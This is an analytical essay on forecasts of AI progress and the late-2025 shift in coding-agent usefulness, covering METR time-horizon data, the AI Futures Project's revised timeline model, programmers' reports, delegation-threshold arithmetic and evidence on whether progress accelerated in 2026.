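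Karpathy expected agents to take a decade, which is different from calling them impossible. His prediction is compatible with his later statement that coding agents basically began to work in December 2025, if he meant a digital employee that could do any kind of office work. For coding agents alone, ten years would have been far too long. Kokotajlo's general answer to such predictions was that researchers had overcome one supposed limit of AI after another over the previous ten years. That is a reason to distrust confident claims about limits, but it doesn't show how long the next limit will last.

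### The forecasts on Metaculus

Expectations rose sharply just before they fell. In early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, Altman wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI that can do almost any intellectual work. Hassabis said AGI was probably three to five years away. *AI 2027*, published in April, added to the excitement, although its authors expected superhuman coders about a year and a half later than in their story.

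At the start of 2025, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the first general AI in July 2031. By January 2026, the date had moved back two years and four months, to November 2033. Wiblin thinks this fairly reflects the mood in the industry. But the date combines many people's forecasts without a shared explanation, so the shift could be due to poor experiences with agents, Ord's arguments, or the end of the excitement about reasoning models.

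In a Guardian article excerpted in Briefly's *Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, AI risk expert Malcolm Murray said many people had pushed their timelines back over the past year as they realised how "jagged" AI performance was. A jagged AI is excellent at some tasks and poor at others that seem no harder to a person. The Remote Labor Index results fit this description, but Murray was giving his impression of what other people thought, and they are not named in the excerpt.

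### The AI Futures Project's new model

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, gave its reasons in far more detail. In December 2025 it released a new mathematical model of AI progress. The new model's forecast for the full automation of coding was three to five years later than the old model's, depending on the version of the old model.

The new model extends METR's trend in time horizons. The researchers guess how long a horizon an AI would need to qualify as an Automated Coder, which could replace a company's entire coding staff. They then adjust the trend because growth in computing power and staff may slow, which would delay the milestone, and because AI may speed up AI research, which would bring it closer. They also expect each doubling of the horizon to take less time than the last, because an AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon.

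For the comparison, they used an earlier milestone called the superhuman coder, an AI as productive as a much larger and faster team of a company's best programmers. With the parameters that Eli Lifland, one of the authors, considered most likely, the old model gave January 2027 and the new one gave December 2031. The authors divide the difference of about five years as follows:

| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
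|---|---|
| Smaller speed-up of research from AI before the milestone | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Computing power for experiments as a limit on research | 1 year |
| New values for other parameters, mostly for the time horizon | 1 year |

The largest item mainly corrects mistakes in the old model. Each software improvement is harder to find than the last, so part of any increase in research speed goes into keeping up the existing pace. In the old model, permanently doubling the speed of software research made software improve twice as fast permanently. The old model also overestimated how much AI would speed up research before it became a superhuman coder, and a programming error caused about half of that overestimate.

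The performance of agents directly accounted for only 0.6 years of the five-year delay, or about an eighth, because the 80% time horizon had grown more slowly than the forecasters expected. This leaves out the strong 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, they note, because their forecasting model uses only 80% horizons. METR's 80% figures are also uncertain, so even this evidence of slower progress was weak. The forecasters say that better modelling changed their views more than new evidence did.

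The forecast depends just as much on the shape of the trend. With Kokotajlo's parameters, the model predicts an Automated Coder in 2029 if each doubling comes sooner than the last, and in 2034 if the doubling time stays constant. If the doubling time stays at about four months, as it seemed to be after reinforcement learning took off, the date is 2030. The data available in December 2025 were not enough to show which assumption was right.

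Both men then adjusted the model's results using their own judgement. Lifland moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. He gave it a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of taking until after 2085. Kokotajlo moved his median from 2029 to 2030. He felt that the milestone could not be more than five years away after so much progress in coding agents over the previous year, but he kept mostly to the model's result.

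### What changed the forecasters' minds

Several newspapers reported the new model as a retreat from a prediction that AI would take over in 2027. The AI Futures Project replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that it had never been confident in that year. The group had considered 2027 the single most likely year (the mode), and the newspapers compared it with a new median, the date by which the group thought the chance was 50%. A forecast that allows for very long delays usually has a median later than its mode, so the comparison exaggerates the change. TechCentral.ie made this comparison when it reported that the group now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s rather than 2027. Some articles also presented results from Lifland's parameters as Kokotajlo's opinion.

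But the newspapers were right about the direction. The authors' own record shows how their median forecasts moved for AGI, which they define here as an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Reasons they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 | Lifland: early versions of the old model, and better test results than he expected |
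| February to April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Kokotajlo: an argument about the gap between benchmarks and real work. Lifland: results of the old model |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Lifland: corrections to the old model, and "downlift" |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: progress somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*. Lifland: early results of the new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The new model, with adjustments |

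After *AI 2027* was published, Kokotajlo's median therefore moved by two to three years and Lifland's by about four. Given the date, Lifland probably used "downlift" to refer to METR's finding that AI had slowed programmers down. This is the clearest case of evidence from use changing one of these forecasts, though he also cited corrections to the model. His other revisions in 2025 came mainly from modelling.

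Kokotajlo's reasons were more mixed. In August he discussed timelines with Ryan Greenblatt and said he broadly agreed with him. Greenblatt had written about how GPT-5 and other developments that year had changed his own forecast. In November Kokotajlo judged that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in his scenario, *AI 2027*. He based both judgments on evidence, but the scenario described unusually fast progress, so events could fall behind it while still moving at the usual pace or faster.

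Kokotajlo noted in December that METR's horizons had been growing faster since 2024, and that other benchmarks showed a similar change. He thought the most likely explanation was the rapid increase in reinforcement learning, which companies could not sustain once it took up most of their computing power for training. Like Ord, he expected a slowdown that had not yet appeared in the measurements. He also said he had private information that would probably shorten his timeline within a few months. By April 2026 he had brought his median for an Automated Coder forward to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

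## November 2025 to February 2026: coding agents become usable, and why it seemed sudden

While the AI Futures Project was finishing the forecasting model that moved its predicted dates later, programmers began to report that coding agents could do most of their programming. They said the change had happened within a few weeks. Most test scores from those weeks show no comparable jump, so it is unclear how much the agents themselves had changed.

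### Four models in 24 days

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for coding agents, a day later. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, and its announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, calls it the best model in the world for coding and agents. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and its *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) describes it as a model for professional work and long-running agents. Many programmers used the Anthropic and OpenAI models through the companies' own harnesses, Claude Code and Codex. Both predated these models, and Claude Code was about nine months old when Opus 4.5 came out.

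Opus 4.5 was also much cheaper than its predecessor. Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models from $15 to $5 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and from $75 to $25 per million output tokens. It also dropped the special limits on Opus in its subscriptions, so people on the larger plans could use its best model about as much as they could previously use the cheaper Sonnet. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.5 at a medium setting matched the best SWE-bench Verified score of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released eight weeks earlier, with 76% fewer output tokens. At the two models' prices, that output cost 60% less.

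### What programmers reported

The best-known convert was Karpathy, who had said in October that agents "just don't work". According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, he wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November and left the rest to agents. In December the proportions reversed. He called this the biggest change to how he worked in about two decades of programming, and thought that Claude and Codex had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence". In one example, described in Latent Space's *WTF Happened in December 2025?* (2026), he asked an agent to set up a language model on a local machine. The agent configured access, downloaded and tested the model, built an interface and wrote a report, and he hardly had to intervene.

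Willison (2026), in *10 posts tagged “november-2025-inflection”*, collects similar accounts. Paul Ford, who used to run a software consultancy, wrote in the New York Times that coding tools had been "halting and clumsy" before November. He was now finishing side projects that had sat untouched for a decade, and had converted a large data set, a job for which he would once have charged a client $350,000. Max Woolf, who had been sceptical of coding agents, started by using them for small scripts and ended up rebuilding parts of scikit-learn, a large machine learning library, in another programming language. He considered Opus 4.5 and its successors an order of magnitude better than models released months earlier. Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, quotes Adam Tornhill, who stopped writing code by hand in late 2025 after almost four decades.

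Willison's posts are especially useful because he wrote them as events unfolded. In *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, Willison (2025) describes using Opus 4.5 for a weekend before its release. In two days it did most of the work on a new version of one of his programs, changing 39 files. When his access ended on Sunday evening with some of the work unfinished, he switched back to Sonnet 4.5 and kept working at the same pace. He thought Opus 4.5 was an excellent model, but could not say with confidence that his work had revealed a meaningful difference between the two.

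Six weeks later, Willison called the new models an inflection point, where incremental improvement "tips across an invisible capability line" and many harder problems become solvable. During those weeks, he had spent more time using agents for long tasks. In December, he used Codex and GPT-5.2 to convert JustHTML, a program that reads web pages, from Python to JavaScript. Willison (2025) reports in *GPT-5.2* that the agent worked on one such conversion for nearly four hours without interference and delivered exactly what he had specified.

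### How far to trust the reports

Programmers like Karpathy and Tornhill are reliable witnesses to how much of their code they still write by hand. Karpathy was also contradicting an opinion he had defended in public two months earlier. He said agents still made wrong assumptions without checking them, failed to ask for clarification and wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do. He advised people to "watch them like a hawk" on code that mattered.

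Programmers are much worse at judging how much time agents save, as METR's first trial showed. Woolf's "order of magnitude" and Ford's $350,000 are estimates of this kind, and nobody checked them against a comparable job done without an agent.

The timing of the reports is also weak evidence of when agents improved. Fowler points out that the Christmas break gave people who were usually too busy a couple of weeks to try the new models. Adoption that would otherwise have been spread over months could have happened in those two weeks, and some of those people might have been nearly as impressed by the models available in October. Observers also differ slightly on the date, with Ford choosing November and Karpathy December. Willison and Fowler both place GPT-5.2 in November, although OpenAI released it on 11 December.

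The people describing the change also read one another. By February, Willison's blog had a tag for the claim that something had happened in late 2025, and Latent Space had built a website about it. Latent Space admitted that many influencers make their living by praising whichever model came out last. People whose agents failed had less reason to write about it. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Rolls Out Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) reports that in an early test by ZDNet, Opus 4.5 succeeded at only half of the programming tasks, failing to build a working WordPress add-on and to rewrite a function that handles amounts of money.

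### METR's second trial

METR had started a new trial in August 2025 to test whether newer tools still slowed developers down. It recruited 57 experienced open-source developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. For each task, METR again chose at random whether the developer could use AI. It published the results in February 2026 but warned that they were an unreliable guide to the current effect of AI.

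| Developers | Change in completion time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, ten returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The change among returning developers is striking, but both new confidence intervals include zero. METR gives only one estimate per group for a trial that began three months before Opus 4.5 was released, so we can't tell from these figures whether anything changed in November.

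The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. Holding back such tasks can make a trial greatly underestimate how much time AI saves. Suppose a developer has 100 equally long tasks, and AI saves 5% of the time on 70 of them and 50% on the other 30. The average saving is 18.5%, but if the developer submits only the first 70, the trial will show a saving of 5%.

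Other problems probably pushed the estimates in the same direction. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the slowest ones, work without AI would look faster than it was. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made tedious work by hand less attractive. The recorded times were doubtful for people who worked on something else while an agent ran.

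METR concludes that its estimates probably understate the benefit, and that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier. But it calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) goes further, describing the results as evidence that recent models cause "material acceleration". The more cautious wording is easier to defend because the intervals are wide.

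The developers' reluctance to work without AI is good evidence that agents had become part of how they worked. Some turned down $50 an hour to work on projects of their own choosing because they would have had to do half the work without AI. One participant compared programming by hand with walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. The reluctance is weaker evidence of how much faster they had become, because people may prefer a tool that saves effort even if it saves little time.

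### How widely people used agents

In February 2026, Claude Code wrote about 4% of commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, according to METR. Latent Space cites an estimate of about 5% from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Either figure is high for a year-old tool, and neither includes Codex or other agents. But a commit can be large or trivial, and each figure covers only one point in time. Latent Space concedes that it lacks data over time, which would be needed to tell whether use jumped in November or had been climbing all year.

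Spending figures make it unlikely that the excitement about agents was only talk, although they cover every use of AI. Wiblin reported in July 2026 that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had been growing at an annualised rate of 700% for six months, so it had almost tripled in that time. The cost of renting the H100, an AI chip from 2022, had also risen by half since December, even though the world's supply of computing power for AI was tripling every year. Revenue grew fastest in the last three of those months, well after the holidays, so agents were still gaining users or doing more for existing ones.

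### When delegating pays

Wiblin offers an explanation that requires no sudden advance. As models improved, their chance of making a mistake at each step kept falling, until delegating a well-specified task became faster than doing it by hand.

Suppose that a task takes a programmer T minutes by hand. Specifying it for an agent takes s minutes, and checking the result takes c minutes. The agent succeeds with probability q. If it fails, the programmer does the task by hand after all. On average, delegating therefore takes s + c + (1 − q) × T minutes, which is less than T if

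q > (s + c) / T

For a one-hour task with 20 minutes of specifying and checking, the agent has to succeed more than a third of the time. If the task has 20 steps and the agent cannot repair its errors, the result depends on its accuracy per step as follows:

| Success per step | Success on the task | Average time if delegated | Compared with one hour by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 73 minutes | 13 minutes lost |
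| 94% | 29% | 63 minutes | 3 minutes lost |
| 95% | 36% | 58 minutes | 2 minutes saved |
| 97% | 54% | 47 minutes | 13 minutes saved |
| 99% | 82% | 31 minutes | 29 minutes saved |

When the agent's success rate on each step rises from 94% to 95%, delegating the task goes from wasting time on average to saving it. A programmer who decides based on average time would switch from never delegating this task to always delegating it. The same improvement would be barely visible on a test of single steps.

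The table also shows a weakness in the explanation. Just past the threshold, the programmer saves only two minutes, which hardly accounts for what Karpathy described as the biggest change in two decades. The explanation still needs a reason why the benefit grows quickly once an agent is worth using.

Delegating to an agent may take less of a programmer's time once the programmer trusts it. A programmer who doesn't trust an agent may watch it work. If a run takes 15 minutes, watching it raises the overhead from 20 minutes to 35, and the agent needs to succeed 58% of the time, or about 97.3% per step. Once the programmer feels safe doing something else during the run, those 15 minutes no longer count and the threshold falls back to 33%. A small gain in reliability can therefore both make success more likely and free the programmer's attention. Some developers in METR's second trial were already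 working this way, and some ran several agents at once.

Failed attempts can also do damage. If the damage takes 30 minutes to clean up, the condition becomes q > (s + c + 30) / (T + 30), and the threshold for the same one-hour task rises from 33% to 56%. People who work on fragile or critical code should therefore adopt agents later than people who build prototypes.

Many of the tasks that excited people in late 2025 were ones they would never have done by hand. Ford's side projects had waited for ten years, and Karpathy said the main benefit for him was being able to do more, not working faster. Delegating such a task makes sense if the expected value of the result is worth the effort of specifying and checking it, however long it would take by hand. This could explain why agents delighted many programmers while METR measured only a modest effect on tasks developers had already planned.

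Programmers have different thresholds for adopting agents because their tasks, overheads and consequences of failure differ. Steady improvement alone would therefore win them over one after another, perhaps over several years. The explanation for why so many changed their habits within weeks must also include events that affected everyone at once, such as new models, a lower price and a holiday.

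### The half-life model

Ord's half-life model connects the threshold with METR's time horizons. If an agent runs a constant risk of failure per minute of human working time, its chance of finishing a task of length t is

q = 2^(−t / H)

where H is its half-life, the length of task on which it succeeds half the time. For a one-hour task with 20 minutes of overhead, q exceeds one third once the half-life exceeds 38 minutes. If each of the 20 steps takes three minutes, 94% accuracy per step corresponds to a half-life of 34 minutes and 95% to a half-life of 41. At METR's original pace of one doubling every seven months, an agent would cross that gap in less than two months.

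METR's measured horizons had passed 38 minutes long before November, but they are based on the speed of people new to the code, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. Dividing by these factors converts GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes to between 8 and 27 minutes of an experienced maintainer's time, and Opus 4.5's 289 minutes to between 16 and 58. On this rough conversion, GPT-5 in August was still below the 38-minute threshold for a one-hour task, and Opus 4.5 may have been above it. The calculation rests on a handful of comparisons, an assumed overhead and a horizon with a very wide margin of error, so it shows only that METR's trend is compatible with agents becoming worthwhile for experienced programmers around the end of 2025.

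The model also predicts how much longer users who need higher success rates will have to wait. When the risk of failure per minute halves, the length of task agents can do doubles at every success rate. Agents that can do day-long tasks half the time will therefore do them 99% of the time after enough further doublings. Ord estimated the delays for a doubling time of seven months. The last column applies the same formula to four months, which is closer to the pace some forecasters saw after the use of reinforcement learning grew rapidly.

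| Success the user needs | Task length relative to the 50% horizon | Delay if horizons double every 7 months | Delay if they double every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/3 | 11 months | 7 months |
| 90% | 1/7 | 19 months | 11 months |
| 99% | 1/70 | 43 months | 24 months |
| 99.9% | 1/700 | 66 months | 38 months |

A programmer who checks every result can benefit from an agent with a success rate near the top of this table, or even below 50%. A company that wants to run agents unattended needs a rate near the bottom. The programmer could therefore say that an agent works while the company says that the same agent doesn't, and both would be accurate.

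Ord dropped the assumption of constant risk because of a curve that Hamilton (2026) fitted. The curve's shape parameter is 1 if the risk is constant and smaller if the risk falls. According to Zhao, Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. With those values, the 80% horizon is 15% to 28% of the 50% horizon, compared with 32% under constant risk, so users who need high reliability would have to wait longer than the table implies.

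Zhao suggests that the curve may merely reflect a mix of easy and hard tasks, rather than a risk that really falls within each task. The distinction matters little to a user deciding whether to delegate, because someone who cannot tell the easy tasks from the hard ones faces the average success rate either way. With practice, users can learn to tell them apart, delegate the easy ones, and find agents useful sooner than the average implies. Many programmers may have got that practice over the holidays.

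### Why short tests can miss the change

Scores on short tests may barely rise while the tasks an agent can finish get much longer. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha and colleagues measured how many simple additions a model could carry out in one reply with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 completed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. All three can add, so a test of one addition would hardly distinguish them. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that this skill alone does not make a good agent. Anthropic's model was far behind OpenAI's on this test, but a few months later many programmers credited an Anthropic model with the breakthrough.

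Benchmark scores from late 2025 mostly fit this account. The table shows Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number, and Epoch's own measurements on SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | Released | ECI | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 148 | 71% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 151 | No score |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153 | 73% |
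| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 152 | 77% |

Opus 4.5 was not first on the index when it came out, and it scored one point above a model from early October. It also came second on another combined index, from the company Artificial Analysis, where *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reports that it scored 70, level with GPT-5.1 and behind Gemini 3 Pro at 73. Programmers remember the model as a turning point, which would have been hard to predict from these scores alone.

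Scores on some tests of longer work rose more. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents in a command line, Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.8% and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, seven weeks later, scored 58.1%. OpenAI also reported results on GDPval, its own test of well-specified office tasks from 44 occupations. GPT-5.2 equalled or beat professionals on 70.9% of the tasks, compared with 38.8% for GPT-5 four months earlier. These results weaken the claim that scores rose only gradually. But GDPval compares each piece of work with a professional's, so it has a threshold of its own. If the quality of a model's work rises steadily past the professional level on many tasks at about the same time, the score will jump. Longer series of measurements are needed to tell whether the underlying trend also steepened in these months.

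### Training, harnesses and error recovery

The threshold explains why steady progress could look sudden, but not what caused the progress. Wiblin thinks companies did more of the same, with more data, computing power and reinforcement learning. He sees no sign that they had solved any of the problems sceptics considered fundamental, such as continual learning. He says coding agents were their top priority, partly because the companies want to automate their own research. This helps explain why agents became useful in programming first, but not why it happened in one particular month, since companies had been training models this way throughout 2025.

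Harnesses improved at the same time. With Opus 4.5, Anthropic updated Claude Code's planning mode, in which the agent asks questions and then writes a plan that the user can edit before the work begins. Correcting a misunderstanding at that stage takes a minute and can prevent a failed run. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max specifically to keep working after its harness had shortened a long history, so that it could stay with one task over millions of tokens. Anthropic found that better context management, memory and subagents together raised Opus 4.5's score on a test of online research from 70% to 85%, a larger gain than most new models bring.

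But no single harness explains the reports, because users of both Claude Code and Codex noticed the change. Claude Code had also been shortening long histories before November. In *Are we in a GPT-4-style leap that evals can't see?*, Alderson considers Claude Code far ahead of its rivals, whichever model they run. This suggests that a good harness was necessary, but not that the harness was what had changed.

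Better error recovery could improve performance on long tasks especially sharply, because an agent that undoes its mistakes no longer needs to get nearly every step right. Hamilton compares this with Peto's paradox, in which large, long-lived animals do not get more cancer than small ones despite having many more cells that could become cancerous. The large animals probably evolved better ways to correct errors. Hamilton asks whether larger models will likewise become more robust on long tasks, or whether their errors will keep accumulating.

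People seem to have some of this toughness. In METR's data, they succeeded on about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. If their risk of failure had stayed constant over time, they would have succeeded on fewer than 1% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, though he noted that a mix of more and less skilled people would produce a similar curve.

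There is little evidence on how well the agents of late 2025 recovered from errors. Karpathy was impressed by their "tenacity" and said they kept trying where a person would have given up. One of Anthropic's customers reported 50% to 75% fewer errors in tool calls and in building the code. If all errors had fallen by half, from 5% to 2.5% per step, success on a 20-step task would have risen from 36% to 60% with a single release, which is faster than the usual trend. But Anthropic chose this quotation for its advertising, and it covers only errors that produce an error message, which agents were already best at repairing. A risk of failure that falls during a task could be a sign of better recovery, but Zhao's analysis of repeated runs found no clear evidence that the risk fell for Opus 4.5.

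### Which explanation fits

The explanations predict different things about test scores and about who should notice a change.

| Explanation | Test scores | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Steady gains crossed a threshold | Rise at the usual pace | Jumps, at different times for different users |
| Training aimed at coding | Rise faster in coding than elsewhere | Grows in programming first |
| Better harnesses | Rise only when testers use the new harness | Grows among users of that harness |
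| Better error recovery | Rise on long tasks but hardly on short ones | Grows for long tasks |
| A leap that tests do not capture | Rise at the usual pace | Jumps as soon as people switch models |

Under two of them, use would jump without a jump in scores. Alderson raises the second possibility, that models made a leap in late 2025 that standard tests cannot detect. His example is Gemini 3 Pro's taste in visual design, which no common test measures. This is plausible for design, but for programming the best evidence against it is Willison's weekend with Opus 4.5. He switched back to the old model mid-project, with the same harness, and his pace did not change. He should have noticed a leap at once. If the new model was only somewhat better, he would notice later, on tasks hard enough for the older model to fail, which is roughly what he reported in January.

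The threshold explanation also fits the modest gains on most tests, the long tasks that people chose as examples and the continuing complaints about quality. Training aimed at coding is probably the main source of the steady gains, so it is compatible with this explanation. Lower prices and looser limits then gave many more people access to the best model within a few days, shortly before they had time to try it. Better harnesses helped too, but the evidence does not show how much.

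This judgement still rests on scattered evidence. Terminal-Bench and the customer's error rates both offer some evidence of faster improvement than usual, but Willison's comparison was uncontrolled and involved one person and one project. A better test would have many programmers use the leading models of October and December in the same harness, without knowing which was which, and compare how many long tasks they could hand over to each.

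## 2026: did the rate of progress itself rise?

Steady progress can look like a sudden improvement when it crosses a threshold, so the reports of late 2025 do not show whether agents had begun to improve faster. Measurements over a longer period can show this, but only if they distinguish a jump in level from a rise in rate. A jump in level is one unusually large improvement, after which progress continues at its old pace. After a rise in rate, every month brings more improvement than the months before the rise did.

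A one-time jump and a lasting rise in the rate of progress look alike at first. Suppose agents have a time horizon of one hour that doubles every seven months. One exceptional model might double the horizon at once, or a new method might halve the doubling time. Seven months later, the horizon is four hours in either case. After two years, it is about 22 hours if there was only a jump, and about 116 hours if the rate rose. To tell the two apart, testers need to measure several models released after the change, all in the same way.

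### METR's revised horizons

In January 2026, METR revised the tasks behind its time horizons, adding longer ones and removing flawed ones. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) estimates the doubling time over three periods. The last column converts each doubling time into annual growth.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
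| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

The trend appears to have steepened, because estimated growth is faster for more recent periods. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the update, gives a lower estimate of the recent pace, about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. That is one doubling every 110 days, still nearly twice as fast as the original trend of one every seven months.

These estimates depend somewhat on which tasks METR includes. GPT-5's horizon rose from 137 to 214 minutes between the two versions, although the model was the same. METR also did not re-estimate the models from before 2023, so it cannot directly compare the two versions' estimates of growth over the whole period.

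| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | At least 16 hours |

The horizon had already grown more than fivefold between February and November 2025, doubling about every 16 weeks. It doubled about every three months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February to GPT-5 in August, and at a pace of once every six months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 in November. Measurements of so few models are too noisy to establish a slowdown, but they show no sign that progress sped up just before programmers changed their minds.

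The values up to Opus 4.5 come from METR's January table. In March METR corrected its method, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. With a doubling time of 89 days, a 20% cut equals about one month of progress. Even if the full cut applied to Opus 4.5 and none to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon would still have grown more than fourfold in the nine months between them.

### Beyond the longest tasks

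Opus 4.6 came two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Taken at face value, the two models' estimated horizons imply a doubling in about two months. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* records its author's surprise. When Opus 4.5 was the best model, with a horizon of about five hours, the author's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with an 80% chance of more than about 15 hours. By February, Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, half the year-end median.

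However, the apparent jump may be partly measurement error. METR's January interval for Opus 4.5 had an upper limit of about 12 hours, 2.3 times the estimate. The older set of tasks had given an upper limit 4.4 times the estimate, so the revision narrowed the interval, but it was still too wide to establish a change of pace from two models.

METR could say only that Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours. Opus 4.5's horizon was about five hours in late November, and doubling every 89 days would have brought that to roughly 13 hours four months later. Mythos Preview was above that figure, though it would be on trend if METR had slightly underestimated Opus 4.5.

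METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks. To measure a horizon well, testers need many tasks both shorter and longer than it. METR had just 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it had timed people on only five of them, so the other 26 lengths are estimates. If a model solves most of the longest tasks, a few successes, failures or wrong estimates can move its horizon by many hours. In June, METR obtained three incompatible values for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and did not consider them robust.

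The 80% horizon may have changed more abruptly. On the old tasks, it grew much more slowly than the 50% horizon during 2025, and it was 27 minutes for Opus 4.5. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, gives about four hours for Mythos Preview. That would be a ninefold increase in a few months, but the two figures come from different sets of tasks. The 80% horizon is also very sensitive to the slope of the curve.

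METR published its next update on 20 November 2026. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Exponential growth can have a constant doubling time, so this finding is evidence that rapid progress continued, but not that it sped up again.

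### The bend of 2024 in Epoch's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) depends less on any one set of tasks. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. That was about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier pace of about 8 points a year.

Naam cites a rule of thumb that, among the models METR tested, about five extra ECI points went with a doubling of the 80% horizon. At 8 points a year, the horizon would double every seven or eight months, close to METR's original trend. At 15 points a year, it would double every four months. Both measures suggest that progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, though they are not fully independent, because METR's tasks overlap with the kind of tests in the ECI.

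There was no similar change in late 2025. By this measure, the best released models kept improving through that winter at about the pace they had kept for a year or more. GPT-5 scored 150 when it came out in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 167, a gain of about 16 points a year. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch estimates a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024.

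Reinforcement learning most likely caused the earlier bend, although the first reasoning model came out five months after the date Epoch gives for it. A line fitted to noisy scores can easily place a bend a few months too early. Like Ord and Kokotajlo, *METR Time Horizons* predicts that companies cannot keep scaling up reinforcement learning so quickly, and that growth will return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027. The ECI had shown no such slowdown by September 2026.

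People write new benchmarks in response to what the latest models can do, and companies train models with existing benchmarks in mind. dprkay's Shortform (2026), a set of pseudonymous notes on the forum LessWrong, suggests that this could bias indexes like the ECI towards straight lines. If so, the ECI might hide a real change of pace.

### The jump at Mythos

Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, the AECI, which includes models it has not released. Mythos Preview scored well above Anthropic's previous trend. Its size may explain this, since according to leaked information it belongs to a new tier of models larger than Opus. Training a much larger model produces a jump in level, but if the next models are no larger, progress returns to its earlier pace.

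On this view, 2026 brought one big step but no lasting acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he was always sceptical of this explanation but considers it a valid reading of the released models. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) He thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out, because those scores kept rising quickly after Mythos. Including them raised estimates of the rate at which Anthropic's models were improving from about 1.7 times the old pace to about 1.9 times.

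The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists the three unreleased models as Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July 2026, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Much of the evidence against a single jump therefore comes from models that Anthropic finished more than seven months after Opus 4.5.

### METR's assessment inside Anthropic

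The estimate of 1.9 comes from METR, whose staff examined Anthropic's research between 12 August and 29 October 2026. They wanted to know how fast the company's models were improving and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. Anthropic gave them scores for unreleased models, records of the computing power used in training, internal surveys, data on code and staff numbers, and about 15 interviews. It withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

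In return, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR submitted about 100 pages. In the public version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state its overall conclusions and say when they depended on redacted evidence, but it concedes that readers have to rely on its judgement far more than they should on a question this important.

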